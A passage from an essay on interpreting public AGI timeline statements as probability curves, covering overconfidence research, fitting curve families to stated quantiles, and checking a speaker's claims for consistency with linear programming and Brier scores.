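| "about 2045" | $F(2045)$ near 0.5 (record 0.25–0.6) | 2045 |
| "by 2030" | $F(2030) \ge 0.5$ | 2030, or 2027 as a range |
| "within ten years" | $F(2035) \ge 0.5$ | 2035, or 2030 as a range |
| "during this century" | $F(2100) \ge 0.5$ | 2100, or 2062 as a range |
| "not before 2040" | $F(2039) \le 0.5$ | 2040 |
| "as early as 2026" | $0 < F(2026) < 0.5$ | 2026 |
| "two to three years" | $F(2027) \le 0.5 \le F(2028)$ | 2027 |

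If the claim also has a likelihood word, the range for that word replaces the 0.5.

Someone who names a single year, as in **"about 2045"**, without calling it a limit, is most likely giving a central estimate. But the year could be the mode, where the curve may still be far below 0.5, as Kokotajlo's is at his. The recorded range therefore extends much further below 0.5 than above it.

Someone who forecasts arrival "by 2030" must think it more likely than not, so the probability of arrival by that date should be above 0.5. This threshold is deliberately low, since a plain "will" usually expresses much more confidence. The constraint only requires the median to be no later than 2030. "By 2030" may or may not include 2030 itself, which hardly matters for a forecast about 2060 but does matter for one about next year.

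**"Within ten years"** is also a deadline, but its date depends on when the speaker said it. If a newspaper quotes a 2022 interview in 2025, readers may take the deadline to be 2035 instead of 2032. People also like round numbers, so "ten years" may mean anything from about eight to fifteen.

**"During this century"** can safely be read as an end-date, because everyone who says it accepts that AI will probably exist by 2100. But it is nearly useless for locating the median, since one speaker may expect AGI in 2030 and another in 2095, and the midpoint of 2062 describes neither view. The denial, "not this century", is more informative because it requires the curve to stay at or below 0.5 until 2100.

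**"Not before 2040."** Most people who say this probably mean that the chance of AI arriving before 2040 is well below 50%, but their words allow anything up to 50%. The statement gives no date by which they expect AI, and it is compatible with believing that AI will never arrive. Recording it as a median of 2040 would make a skeptic appear to predict AGI in 2040.

**"As early as 2026"** gives the earliest date the speaker finds plausible, since a speaker who thought arrival in 2026 probable would normally have said "by 2026" or "in 2026". The phrase therefore constrains the curve very little. An analyst who needs a point at the lower end could enter 2026 as the 5% or 10% quantile, but should record that this is a guess about what the speaker meant.

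**"Two to three years."** The speaker may mean a spread of possible dates, or one central date known only roughly. If they mean a central date, the median lies inside the range by definition. If they mean a spread that holds at least half of the probability, the median also lies inside it, because at most half is left for dates on either side. The constraint in the table is therefore fairly safe, but it doesn't determine how quickly the curve rises between the two dates.

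### How the question affects the date

People often answer with a date that somebody else chose. AI Impacts describes a person who believes that AI is more likely than not by 2020. An interviewer asks whether there will be AI in 2060, the person says yes, and the coder records 2060 as the earliest probable year. The answer correctly implies that the person's median is no later than 2060, but 2060 is at least 40 years too late as an estimate of that median.

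Denials have the opposite bias. Someone who disagrees that human-level AI will exist in 2050 is assigned a latest improbable year of 2050, but might have said the same about 2065. AI Impacts therefore treats its graph of earliest probable years as a bound, and says that a graph of people's real 50% dates would lie somewhere to its left. The same bias complicates comparisons with surveys, where people usually name their own median.

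Suppose an interviewer asks the invented speaker, whose median is three years, only whether AI will do every remote job within fifteen years. The speaker says yes. A coder who treats fifteen years as the speaker's central estimate records a figure five times the real median. If the interviewer also asks about two years and the speaker says no, the two answers place the median between two and fifteen years. A yes for five years would narrow that to between two and five. Dates that an interviewer chose can therefore be quite informative, if the coder records each one as a bound and notes who brought it up.

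### How much probability a spoken range holds

Converting a range into two points on the curve requires the probability that the speaker puts inside it. Suppose "two to three years" holds 90%, with the rest split evenly on both sides. Then $F(2) = 0.05$ and $F(3) = 0.95$, with time in years from the statement. If the range holds only 50%, $F(2) = 0.25$ and $F(3) = 0.75$. Three years without AGI would count heavily against a speaker who meant 90%, but less heavily against one who meant 50%, and so gave that outcome a one-in-four chance.

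Psychologists have studied ranges mostly with general-knowledge questions, because the answers are known. The usual measure is the *hit rate*, the share of ranges that contain the true value. Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, asked three groups of 43 or 44 people the same 42 questions, but had each group give ranges in a different way.

| Instruction | Hit rate |
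|---|---|
| Choose a range you feel comfortable with, as if a friend had asked in conversation | 55% |
| Give a range that you are 95% sure contains the answer | 43% |
| Give a best guess and a plus-or-minus error | 45% |

The conversational version is the closest to a public remark about AGI. Its 55% hit rate is slightly inflated because participants could choose a scale that covered every possible answer. Excluding responses that used such a scale, the hit rate was 46%. Telling participants to be 95% sure did not significantly change the width of their ranges.

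Hit rates measure accuracy, but describing a speaker's belief requires knowing how sure the speaker felt. Teigen and Jørgensen (2005) measured this directly in *When 90% confidence intervals are 50% certain*. According to *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, participants gave ranges meant to capture a quantity, such as Spain's population, with, say, 90% confidence. They later estimated how likely their own ranges were to contain it. For 90% ranges, the estimate could be 50% or less, and the hit rates were lower still. The width of the ranges barely changed with the confidence level requested.

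People seem to give ranges of roughly the same customary width whatever the instructions. In Teigen and Jørgensen's experiments, people were less overconfident when they gave 50% ranges or ranges with no assigned probability, which suggests that an ordinary spoken range is closer to a 50% range than to a 90% one. A reader who commented on *The case for overconfidence is overstated*, an essay about these experiments, made the same guess about everyday ranges.

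### Why people give narrow ranges

A range wide enough to be safe is often too wide to be useful. Yaniv and Foster describe an earlier experiment in which participants compared two estimates of how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987, "140–150" and "50–300". Although participants knew that the right answer was 159, 90% of them preferred "140–150". Yaniv and Foster's *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* describes this as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. *The case for overconfidence is overstated* gives the example of a dinner guest who says "5:30ish", which is more helpful than "between 5 and 8" but less likely to be right.

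Yaniv and Foster add that listeners can appreciate an informative answer immediately but can check its accuracy only later. For AGI forecasts, that check may be decades away, so the pressure to give a narrow range should be especially strong.

People who know little don't reliably widen their ranges enough. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) let people choose how precise to be, and they often gave answers more precise than their own confidence justified, particularly when they knew little. Many preferred to say "don't know" when they had that option. Public figures could say it too, but an interviewer who wants a date may not encourage them. In *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, Soll, Palley and colleagues found that people knew their knowledge was limited but didn't know how to spread out their probabilities to allow for it.

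Expertise doesn't solve the problem either. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, asked information technology professionals and students about the IT industry and about the students' university. On the subject they knew, people gave ranges with midpoints closer to the true value, but they also made the ranges narrower, and the two effects canceled out in how often the ranges contained the true value. An AI researcher's "two to three years" may therefore be centered closer to the true date than a layperson's range without being more likely to contain it.

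Forecasts of software work, which are closer to AI timelines than quiz answers are, have the same fault. *Better Sure than Safe?*, by Jørgensen, Teigen and Moløkken, cites a study in which student programmers gave ranges that they were supposed to be 98% sure would contain the effort a task would take. Only 60% of the ranges contained the actual effort, and training raised this to about 70%. Jørgensen and colleagues then examined real projects and again found ranges much too narrow for their stated confidence. They also report that managers usually attach no probability to a range, only phrases such as "very likely" or "most pessimistic and most optimistic".

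The width of a range still carries some information. For each of Yaniv and Foster's participants, wider ranges tended to go with larger errors, and the average correlation in each of the three groups was between 0.71 and 0.82. If someone says "two to three years" for automated coding and "five to twenty" for robotics, they are probably less certain about robotics. Each correlation was calculated across one person's answers to different questions, so it doesn't show that people who give narrow ranges know more than people who give wide ones.

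### Turning the range into two points

Given this evidence, a reasonable default is to put between 40% and 60% of the speaker's probability inside a range that comes with no stated confidence. The remainder should lean toward later dates, because arrival can't be earlier than today but has no latest possible date. If "two to three years" holds 50% and two thirds of the rest falls after it, then

$$F(2) = \tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.5 \approx 0.17, \qquad F(3) \approx 0.17 + 0.5 = 0.67.$$

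The two-thirds share is an assumption, so other values are worth trying. A share of one half gives $F(3) = 0.75$, and three quarters gives about 0.63.

Widening the range by a fixed factor to correct for overconfidence would be a mistake. Yaniv and Foster found that participants' 95% ranges would have to be a median of 17 times as wide to contain 95% of the answers. Stretching "two to three years" by 17 around its midpoint gives a range from six years ago to eleven years from now. The estimated factor also varies with the method. Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, found ranges that were sometimes only 40% as wide as they should have been, which calls for a factor of 2.5. Any such factor adjusts for the speaker's errors, so it does not belong in a description of what the speaker believes.

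An interviewer who can still reach the speaker can improve on the default by asking for the range first and the confidence in it afterwards. Overcoming Bias' *How To Survey Confidence* quotes a study of experts that used this order and got a hit rate of 68.1% for 80% ranges, a clear improvement on earlier studies. Asking for the two ends separately also helps. *The case for overconfidence is overstated* cites an experiment in which 80% ranges contained the answer 39% of the time when people gave a single range, and 57% when they gave the lower and upper limits separately. For AGI, the interviewer could ask "What date would strike you as improbably early?" and then "What date would strike you as improbably late?" Teigen and Jørgensen found that people give wider ranges when asked questions like these.

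## Fitting a curve through the points

The invented speaker's two claims, a 50% chance within three years and a 90% chance within fifteen, fix the arrival curve at two dates. They also limit it at every other date, because an arrival curve can't fall. The probability must be between 0% and 50% by year one, between 50% and 90% by year five, and between 90% and 100% by year thirty.

These extremes could reflect reasonable views. A speaker who thinks everything depends on a training run that finishes in the third year could put almost nothing on year one. If the same speaker thinks any remaining problems will take at most two more years to fix, the curve could be close to 90% by year five. Someone who expects steady progress could make the same two claims.

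The points also set a lower limit on the mean but no upper limit. The mean is lowest if half of the probability falls at once, the next 40% just after year three and the last 10% just after year fifteen, which gives $0.4 \times 3 + 0.1 \times 15 = 2.7$ years. Bissonnette and de Bresser (2018), in *Eliciting Subjective Survival Curves*, studied a similar problem with a representative Dutch sample in which each person had stated a few probabilities of surviving to particular ages. They calculated bounds on each person's survival curve, and on the life expectancy it implies, without assuming a shape for the curve. They also allowed for rounding, which widens the bounds. If the invented speaker's "even chance" could be anything from 45% to 55%, and the "90%" anything from 85% to 95%, the probability by year five is between 45% and 95%.

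Bounds this wide are often no use to someone who needs a single number for year five. Getting one requires a *curve family*, a formula with a few parameters adjusted to fit the points. The number depends partly on the family, so it's worth fitting more than one.

### Two families, two points

The bell-shaped normal distribution is a bad choice here. A normal curve with its median at three years and its 90% quantile at fifteen puts 37% of the probability before the date of the statement. The lognormal and Weibull families avoid this because they start at zero.

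A lognormal curve assumes that the logarithm of the waiting time has a normal distribution. Its quantiles follow

$$\ln t_p = \mu + \sigma z_p,$$

where $t_p$ is the time by which the curve reaches probability $p$, and $z_p$ is the corresponding quantile of the standard normal distribution. Since $z_{0.5} = 0$ and $z_{0.9} = 1.2816$, the speaker's claims give two equations:

$$\ln 3 = \mu, \qquad \ln 15 = \mu + 1.2816\,\sigma.$$

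So $\mu = 1.099$ and $\sigma = (\ln 15 - \ln 3)/1.2816 = 1.256$. *Assurance for clinical trial design with normally distributed outcomes* (2017) uses the same algebra, without the logarithms, to fit a normal distribution to two of an expert's quantiles. The curve now gives a probability for any other date. For year one, $\ln 1 = 0$, and the standard normal distribution has 19% of its probability below $(0 - 1.099)/1.256 = -0.875$, so the probability by year one is 19%.

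The Weibull curve, which engineers use for the lifetimes of equipment, is

$$F(t) = 1 - e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}.$$

The claims require $(3/\lambda)^k = \ln 2$ and $(15/\lambda)^k = \ln 10$. Dividing the second equation by the first gives $5^k = 3.322$, so $k = 0.746$ and $\lambda = 4.90$ years.

| Curve | By year 1 | By year 5 | By year 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points alone | 0–50% | 50–90% | 90–100% |
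| Lognormal | 19% | 66% | 97% |
| Weibull | 26% | 64% | 98% |

The two curves differ by only 2 percentage points at year five, which lies between the speaker's dates. At year one they differ by 7 points, because their hazards start differently. The hazard of a lognormal curve starts at zero, rises to a peak and then declines. The hazard of a Weibull curve with $k$ below 1 is highest at the start and declines from then on. The speaker didn't say whether the hazard starts low or high.

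The year-thirty figures are close, but they imply a 3.3% and a 2.1% chance of still waiting, and the first is more than 1.5 times the second. The lognormal curve has its mode about seven months after the statement, and the Weibull curve has its mode at the moment of the statement. Neither should be reported as the speaker's most likely date, since both come entirely from the formulas. The agreement between the curves at year five shows only that two smooth curves with gradually changing hazards behave alike between the points, so it doesn't narrow the bounds of 50% and 90%.

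### Why a constant hazard fails

The simplest family has a single parameter, a hazard $h$ that never changes:

$$F(t) = 1 - e^{-ht}.$$

A constant hazard gives the Weibull curve with $k = 1$, which has only one free parameter and so can match both of the speaker's points only by luck. If the chance of arrival within three years is 50%, the chance of no arrival halves every three years. After fifteen years it has halved five times, to $1/32$, so the curve gives 97% by year fifteen, where the speaker gave 90%. Setting the hazard to match the 90% instead gives only 37% by year three, where the speaker gave 50%.

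The speaker's hazard falls over time. This is reasonable, because someone who doesn't know how hard the problem is should take each year of failure as evidence that it is hard.

A never-mass can have the same effect. Lognormal and Weibull curves always climb toward 100%, so a speaker who puts probability $n$ on "never" needs

$$F(t) = (1 - n)\,G(t),$$

where $G$ is an ordinary curve for the cases in which the milestone does arrive. With a never-mass of 5%, $G$ has to pass through $0.5/0.95 = 52.6\%$ at year three and $0.9/0.95 = 94.7\%$ at year fifteen. Refitting gives the following probabilities of arrival, with "never" included:

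| Curve | By year 1 | By year 5 | By year 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, 5% never | 15% | 68% | 94% |
| Weibull, 5% never | 24% | 65% | 95% |
| Constant hazard, 8% never | 21% | 67% | 92% |

With a never-mass of about 8%, as in the last row, a constant hazard fits both of the speaker's points. If the milestone does eventually arrive, it has about a 23% chance of arriving in each year that it hasn't already. The speaker may therefore think that the yearly chance falls over time, or that it is steady unless the milestone is impossible. The two claims fit either view, but asking the speaker directly about "never" would help distinguish them.

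Surveys have dealt with "never" in different ways. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) took forecasts of more than 5,000 years to mean that the respondent thought the scenario would never happen, and 15 of its 164 respondents gave at least one. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) asked separately for the probability that AI would never have experiences of its own. The median answer was 10% among the 582 AI researchers surveyed and 25% among the 825 American adults. A person who puts 25% on "never" has no 90% quantile, yet about half of the respondents had to name a year for 90%, with no option to answer "never". Dreksler and colleagues note that this may have made those forecasts earlier and less reliable.

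### A single point fixes very little

Many people give only one probability. In a 2018 Metaculus forecast, Daniel Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance that AI would reach parity with human intelligence by 2040. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a history of forecasts by Kokotajlo and a colleague, tentatively converts this to a median: "which maybe means something like 2070 median?" The 30% figure implies only that any median is later than 2040. It is also consistent with a 70% chance that AI never reaches parity, in which case there would be no median.

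A constant hazard is the easiest way to get a number. A 30% chance over 22 years means $h = -\ln(0.7)/22 = 0.0162$ a year. The median is then $\ln 2 / 0.0162 = 42.8$ years after 2018, or about 2061. That is nine years earlier than AI Futures Project's figure. Lognormal curves can give either date, depending on the $\sigma$ that the analyst chooses:

| Curve through 30% by 2040 | Median | 90% quantile |
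|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, $\sigma = 0.5$ | 2047 | 2072 |
| Lognormal, $\sigma = 1$ | 2055 | 2152 |
| Constant hazard | 2061 | 2160 |
| Lognormal, $\sigma = 1.64$ | 2070 | 2443 |
| Lognormal, $\sigma = 2$ | 2081 | 2833 |

All five curves match everything Kokotajlo said in that forecast. Their medians are up to 34 years apart, and their 90% quantiles are centuries apart.

By early 2020 Kokotajlo had moved to 40% by 2040, which AI Futures Project similarly converts to "maybe something like 2050 median". A constant hazard gives 2047. A lognormal curve that starts in 2020 and reaches 40% in 2040 and 50% in 2050 needs a $\sigma$ of 1.60, almost the same as the 1.64 needed for the 2018 figure. The two conversions are therefore closely consistent, although they look like rough guesses. But Kokotajlo's median moved 20 years earlier under AI Futures Project's conversions and 14 years earlier under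 constant hazards, so the apparent size of his change of mind depends on the conversion method.

The same calculation works for a claim in words, but with a range instead of a point. "Probably within a decade" puts $F(10)$ between 0.60 and 0.85. With a constant hazard, the median is 7.6 years if $F(10)$ is 0.60 and 3.7 years if it is 0.85. A lognormal curve with the invented speaker's $\sigma$ of 1.256 gives 7.3 and 2.7 years. An analyst who assumes that the speaker's uncertainty has one of these shapes could fairly report a median of roughly three to eight years. Without that assumption, the phrase implies only that the median is less than ten years.

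### A range and its tails

When a speaker gives a range, the share of probability inside it affects the fitted curve most at distant dates. Suppose somebody says "two to five years" and the analyst leaves equal probability on each side. The lognormal median is then $\sqrt{2 \times 5} = 3.2$ years whatever the share. The spread is

$$\sigma = \frac{\ln 5 - \ln 2}{2z},$$

where $z$ is 1.2816 for a range that holds 80% and 0.6745 for one that holds 50%. This gives a $\sigma$ of 0.357 or 0.679. The chance that the milestone still hasn't arrived after ten years is:

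| Share of probability inside "two to five years" | Lognormal | Weibull |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.06% | about 1 in 20 billion |
| 50% | 4.5% | 1% |

Reading the phrase as an 80% range on a lognormal curve gives about a 1-in-1,600 chance of waiting more than ten years. Reading it as a 50% range raises the chance to about 1 in 22, so such a wait would be unlucky but unremarkable. The default split for spoken ranges puts half of the probability inside the range and two thirds of the rest after it, which raises the lognormal chance to about 7%.

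For a forecast of "two to five years", the Weibull formula gives odds of 20 billion to 1 that the event happens within ten years, twice the latest date the speaker mentioned. Nobody who makes such a forecast means to express that much confidence.

Choosing between symmetric distributions raises the same problem, as *On the elicitation of continuous, symmetric, unimodal distributions* (2008) shows. The paper fits a normal distribution, a t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom and a Cauchy distribution exactly to one expert's median and quartiles (the 25% and 75% quantiles), and their tails differ widely. For example, if the median is ten years and the quartiles are eight and twelve, the probability of a wait longer than eighteen years is 0.35% under the normal, 1.7% under the t and 7.8% under the Cauchy. The remedy is to ask the expert for another judgment in the tail, such as the 90% quantile.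 For a public statement that nobody can follow up, the safest course is to report only the bound beyond the last stated date.

### A third point

Suppose the invented speaker adds "10% within one year". The three points are now $F(1) = 0.1$, $F(3) = 0.5$ and $F(15) = 0.9$. Neither of the fitted curves matches the new point, since they gave 19% and 26% for year one.

Researchers who analyze surveys about AI have often used the gamma distribution, another two-parameter family. Its scale parameter stretches or shrinks the time axis, and its shape parameter sets the ratios between quantiles. The speaker's 90% quantile is five times the median, which forces the shape to be about 0.59, and the three-year median then sets the scale. With both parameters fixed, the curve has its 10% quantile at about two months and gives a 28% probability by year one, where the speaker said 10%. A two-parameter curve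 can match two points, but it matches a third only by coincidence.

The median of a lognormal curve is the geometric mean of its 10% and 90% quantiles. Here that mean is $\sqrt{1 \times 15} = 3.9$ years, but the stated median is 3 years, so no lognormal curve fits all three points exactly.

#### Choosing which point to miss

An analyst who keeps a two-parameter family must decide how to spread the error among the points. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which surveyed machine learning researchers, fitted a gamma curve to each person's three answers by least squares, as *Forecasting Transformative AI* had done. This method minimizes the sum of $(p_i - q_i)^2$, where $p_i$ is the stated probability at point $i$ and $q_i$ is the fitted one.

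Tom Adamczewski's analysis for AI Impacts of a large 2023 survey of AI researchers found that least squares can badly misrepresent a person's answers. When a gamma curve couldn't fit all three points well, least squares tended to match two and miss the third, which was always the 10% or the 90% point. One respondent gave a 90% chance of arrival within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which by Adamczewski's calculation multiplies the respondent's odds by 777.

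Squared error allows this because it depends only on the size of the difference between two probabilities. Changing 90% to 99.98% adds about 0.01 to the error, and so does changing 50% to 60%. But the first change cuts the chance that the event doesn't happen by then from 1 in 10 to 1 in 5,000, while the second only cuts it from 5 in 10 to 4 in 10.

AI Impacts recommends minimizing the *log loss* instead:

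$$L = -\sum_i \left[\, p_i \ln q_i + (1 - p_i)\ln(1 - q_i) \,\right].$$

Each term is smallest when $q_i = p_i$, so the penalty for an error is how much it raises the term above that minimum. Turning 90% into 99.98% raises it by 0.53, about 26 times as much as the 0.02 from turning 50% into 60%. With log loss, the gamma fits no longer ignored one of the outer points, but they still couldn't pass through all three.

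Another option is to match the most important point exactly. *Elicitation of Weibull priors* (2010) does this for each expert's "most trustworthy specification", partly because experts usually find values near the middle easier to judge than extremes. For the invented speaker, one could hold the median at three years and average the two values of $\sigma$ that the outer points require, 0.857 and 1.256. The resulting lognormal curve gives 15% by year one and 94% by year fifteen, so it misses both outer points by a moderate amount.

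#### Curves that match all three

A third parameter can remove the need for a compromise. The usual candidate is a starting date $s$ other than today. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) uses a shifted log-logistic curve, which can lean to either side or be symmetric, and has a simple formula for its quantiles. For 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles that are more spread out on the late side, the start must satisfy

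$$(t_{0.5} - s)^2 = (t_{0.1} - s)(t_{0.9} - s).$$

For the invented speaker this is $(3 - s)^2 = (1 - s)(15 - s)$, so $s = 0.6$. The curve passes exactly through all three points and gives a 68% probability of arrival by year five. But it gives zero probability of arrival in the first seven months, which the speaker never ruled out.

The curve's start can also fall in the past. In the 2023 survey, the median answers for when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people were 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 for 50% and 50 for 90%. These are medians across respondents, so perhaps nobody gave all three. Solving the equation gives $s = -10$, so the curve begins ten years before the survey. The shifted log-logistic can match any three points that rise with time, but only if the analyst accepts whatever starting date results. Adamczewski writes that he knows of no three-parameter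 family that can match any three points.

The metalog family, which Keelin (2016) introduced, can match three or more points with the start held at zero. It is built from the logistic curve, whose quantiles are a constant plus a multiple of the log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The metalog lets both of those numbers vary with $p$. For a waiting time that can't be negative, the version with three terms is

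$$\ln t_p = a_1 + a_2 \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + a_3\,(p - 0.5)\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Each point gives one equation that is linear in the unknowns, so solving them takes no trial and error. The invented speaker's three points give $a_1 = 1.099$, $a_2 = 0.616$ and $a_3 = 0.291$. The resulting curve gives a 2% probability of arrival within the first six months, 68% by year five and 96% by year thirty.

The metalog can also fail. If the speaker had put 10% within two and a half years and kept the other two points, the equations would still have a solution, but part of the curve would move backward in time, so it wouldn't be an arrival curve. With 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles, this happens when one outer quantile is more than about five times as far from the median as the other, measured on a log scale. Answers of 0% and 100% are also a problem, because their log odds are infinite.

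Dreksler and colleagues planned to fit gamma curves to respondents' answers but dropped them because two parameters couldn't encode three points. Instead, they fitted a metalog to each person's answers and accepted it if it came within one year of every stated point, which it did for 66.4% of respondents. For the others, they tried further families in turn, including a shifted lognormal and a mixture of three skewed bell curves. They found no acceptable curve for 8.9%. The mixture has twelve parameters, so many mixtures would match the same three points equally well. A perfect match at those points is therefore weak evidence that the rest of the curve is right.

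A more transparent method is to interpolate, joining the points without choosing a named family of distributions. The simplest version keeps the hazard constant between consecutive stated dates. If AI hasn't arrived yet, the speaker's chance of it arriving is then 10% in the first year, 25% a year until year three, and 13% a year until year fifteen. This gives 62% by year five, and the jumps in the hazard show clearly where the assumptions are. AI Impacts used smooth interpolating curves that pass through every stated point. Adamczewski developed them and keeps the mathematical details proprietary, but the curves he fitted to the survey are public.

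### How much the choice matters

Some of the gamma curves fitted badly, but Adamczewski found that replacing them hardly changed the survey's results. The pooled curve for all respondents was almost the same whether he used gamma curves or curves that matched every answer exactly. Using Weibull or generalized gamma curves, or switching from squared error to log loss, also made little difference. He calls the numerical effect of his own curves "minimal", although he is highly confident that they are an improvement.

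His recommended result still differs greatly from the earlier ones. The original analysis of the question about tasks gave a 20% chance by 2031, 50% by 2047 and 80% by 2110, while his dates are 2048, 2073 and 2103. The dates changed mostly because he combined the question about tasks with a similar one about occupations and pooled the respondents differently. Almost none of the change comes from the fitted curves. The wording of the question affects the dates far more than the curve family does. In the survey's latest wave, answered by researchers in December 2024, the 50% date was 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

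Adamczewski suggests that the effect is small because most of the gamma fits were acceptable, but says he doesn't fully understand it. Errors in the poor fits may also partly cancel when hundreds of curves are combined. In either case, the finding doesn't apply to a single speaker, whose curve has no others to offset its errors. Fitted to the speaker's original two claims, the lognormal curve gives a 19% probability by year one, the Weibull 26% and the gamma 28%, a difference that could matter a good deal to someone who has to act this year.

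Fitting several families of distributions takes a few minutes and shows where they differ, but few analysts seem to do it. *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (2025), a review of how clinical trials use experts' judgments, found only one publication that reported comparing a few distributions, although a standard protocol recommends it. Researchers often seem to have kept a poorly fitting distribution because it was mathematically convenient.

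The best check is to show the curve to the person it is supposed to describe. In *Assurance for clinical trial design with normally distributed outcomes*, the expert can adjust the fitted distribution until it reasonably represents her opinion. Respondents to the AI survey never saw the curves fitted to their answers, and a company head quoted in a newspaper doesn't see one either. If the speaker can be reached, the most useful question is about a date where the candidate curves disagree. For the invented speaker's original claims, that is the first year rather than year five, by which all three families give between 63% and 66%. An answer of 10% for the first year would rule out all three, and one near 20% would favor the lognormal.

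## Checking statements made at the same time

Before fitting a curve, an analyst should check whether one set of probabilities could satisfy all of a speaker's claims. Claims from the same interview, essay or questionnaire are the easiest to check, because the speaker learned little or nothing between making them.

When statements about AI timing conflict, they usually break one of three rules. One is that the arrival curve never falls, so the probability of AGI by a later date can't be lower than the probability by an earlier one. People rarely break this rule when they give numbers, but they can break it when they use words. Suppose someone calls AGI "likely" by 2030 and gives it "an even chance" by 2035. Under the ranges recorded for those phrases, that means at least 60% by 2030 and at most 55% by 2035.

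A milestone also can't be more likely by a given date than another milestone it requires. Let $A$ be the arrival of AI that can do every remote job, and $B$ the arrival of AI that can do every remote programming job. Programming jobs are among the remote jobs, so $A$ cannot happen without $B$, and $P(A) \le P(B)$ for any given date. The rule applies only to probabilities for the same date, so giving $A$ 60% by 2035 and $B$ 50% by 2030 is consistent.

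The last rule connects conditional and unconditional claims:

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(B)\,P(A \mid B).$$

Since $A$ requires $B$ here, the left side is $P(A)$. Suppose a speaker gives $B$ a 60% chance by 2030, and says that if $B$ has arrived by then, there is a 90% chance that $A$ has too. To be consistent, the speaker must give $A$ a $0.6 \times 0.9 = 54\%$ chance by 2030.

### Testing many claims together

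Suppose the same speaker also gives $A$ a 50% chance by 2030. The other two claims together imply 54%, so the three claims are inconsistent, even though any two of them are compatible. Checking the claims only in pairs would miss this inconsistency.

A more general test starts from the possible worlds, meaning every combination of events that the definitions allow. By 2030, either neither milestone has arrived, or only $B$ has, or both have. Give these worlds the unknown probabilities $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, which can't be negative and must add up to 1. Each claim then becomes an equation:

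- 60% for $B$: $x_2 + x_3 = 0.6$
- 50% for $A$: $x_3 = 0.5$
- 90% for $A$ given $B$: $x_3 = 0.9\,(x_2 + x_3)$

The claims are coherent if some values of the unknowns satisfy every line. None do here, since the first and third lines require $x_3$ to be 0.54.

All of these equations are linear, including the conditional one once it is multiplied out. *Linear programming*, a standard method for finding the largest or smallest value of a linear expression under linear constraints, can therefore test a long list of claims at once. The solver in an ordinary spreadsheet can do this. Extra dates add worlds. If $A$ and $B$ can each arrive by 2030, between 2030 and 2040, or later or never, there are six. Twenty yes/no events with no logical links between them would produce over a million, so it helps to include only the milestones and dates that the speaker mentioned.

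The check also works with ranges. If the speaker rounds to the nearest ten, then $A$ is between 45% and 55%, $B$ is between 55% and 65%, and the conditional probability is between 85% and 95%. Rounding can then explain the conflict, because some values fit all three ranges. For example, if $A$ is 50% and $B$ is 56%, the conditional probability is 89%. The same program can also find the lowest and highest values of any single probability that are consistent with the claims. Here the other two claims raise the lower bound on $A$ from 45% to $0.85 \times 0.55 \approx 47\%$.

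### A failure worked through

If a speaker gives $A$ a 60% chance and $B$ a 50% chance by 2030, the equations are $x_3 = 0.6$ and $x_2 + x_3 = 0.5$. In the only solution, the world with $B$ alone has a probability of −10%.

A speaker who makes this mistake can lose money on bets. If the speaker treats each probability as a fair price, a ticket that pays 1 if $A$ arrives by 2030 is worth 0.60 to them, and a similar ticket on $B$ is worth 0.50. An opponent sells the speaker the $A$ ticket for 0.60 and buys a $B$ ticket from them for 0.50. The speaker has then paid 0.10 more than they received.

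| Arrived by 2030 | Speaker collects on $A$ | Speaker pays on $B$ | Speaker's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 | −0.10 |
| $B$ only | 0 | 1 | −1.10 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | −0.10 |

The speaker loses at least 0.10 whatever happens. A set of bets like this is called a *Dutch book*, and one exists exactly when the linear program has no solution. Many solvers can produce the bets directly. The bets show which claims conflict, which helps when the list of claims is long.

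The betting argument assumes that a speaker would take either side at the stated prices and hold both bets at once, but plenty of sensible people would refuse to bet on AGI at all. However, the same mistake also makes the speaker's probabilities less accurate, and showing this doesn't require anyone to bet.

The usual measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. The nearest coherent repair changes the two forecasts as little as possible, by minimizing

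$$(a - 0.6)^2 + (b - 0.5)^2 \quad \text{subject to } a \le b,$$

which gives 55% for each. Adding the scores for the two forecasts gives these totals:

| Arrived by 2030 | Original (60%, 50%) | Repaired (55%, 55%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.410 | 0.405 |
| $B$ only | 0.610 | 0.505 |
| Neither | 0.610 | 0.605 |

The repaired forecasts score better in every outcome. If each pair of forecasts is plotted as a point, the coherent pairs fill a triangle whose corners are the three possible outcomes, and the speaker's pair lies outside it. Moving from outside a triangle to the nearest point in it always brings you closer to all three corners. The total score improves by at least the squared distance moved, which here is $0.05^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.005$. The same reasoning holds for any number of claims.

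The guarantee doesn't cover every coherent repair. Lowering $A$ to 50% and leaving $B$ alone is also coherent, but it raises the total from 0.41 to 0.50 if both milestones arrive.

The repair is also not guaranteed to improve each forecast separately. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) work through a similar case in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*. A forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The nearest consistent forecasts are 45% for both. If the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, the repair improves both forecasts. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was exactly right and the repair makes it worse. The total squared distance from the truth still falls in that case, from 0.04 to 0.025, because the second forecast's squared error falls by more than the first's rises.

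Averaging the two probabilities is a fallback for when we don't know which claim the speaker thought about more carefully. If the speaker is available, it's better to point out the conflict and let them choose. If not, a description of their belief should say that the two claims conflict and record 50–60% for both milestones, since 55% alone would hide the contradiction.

### Consistency scores for language models

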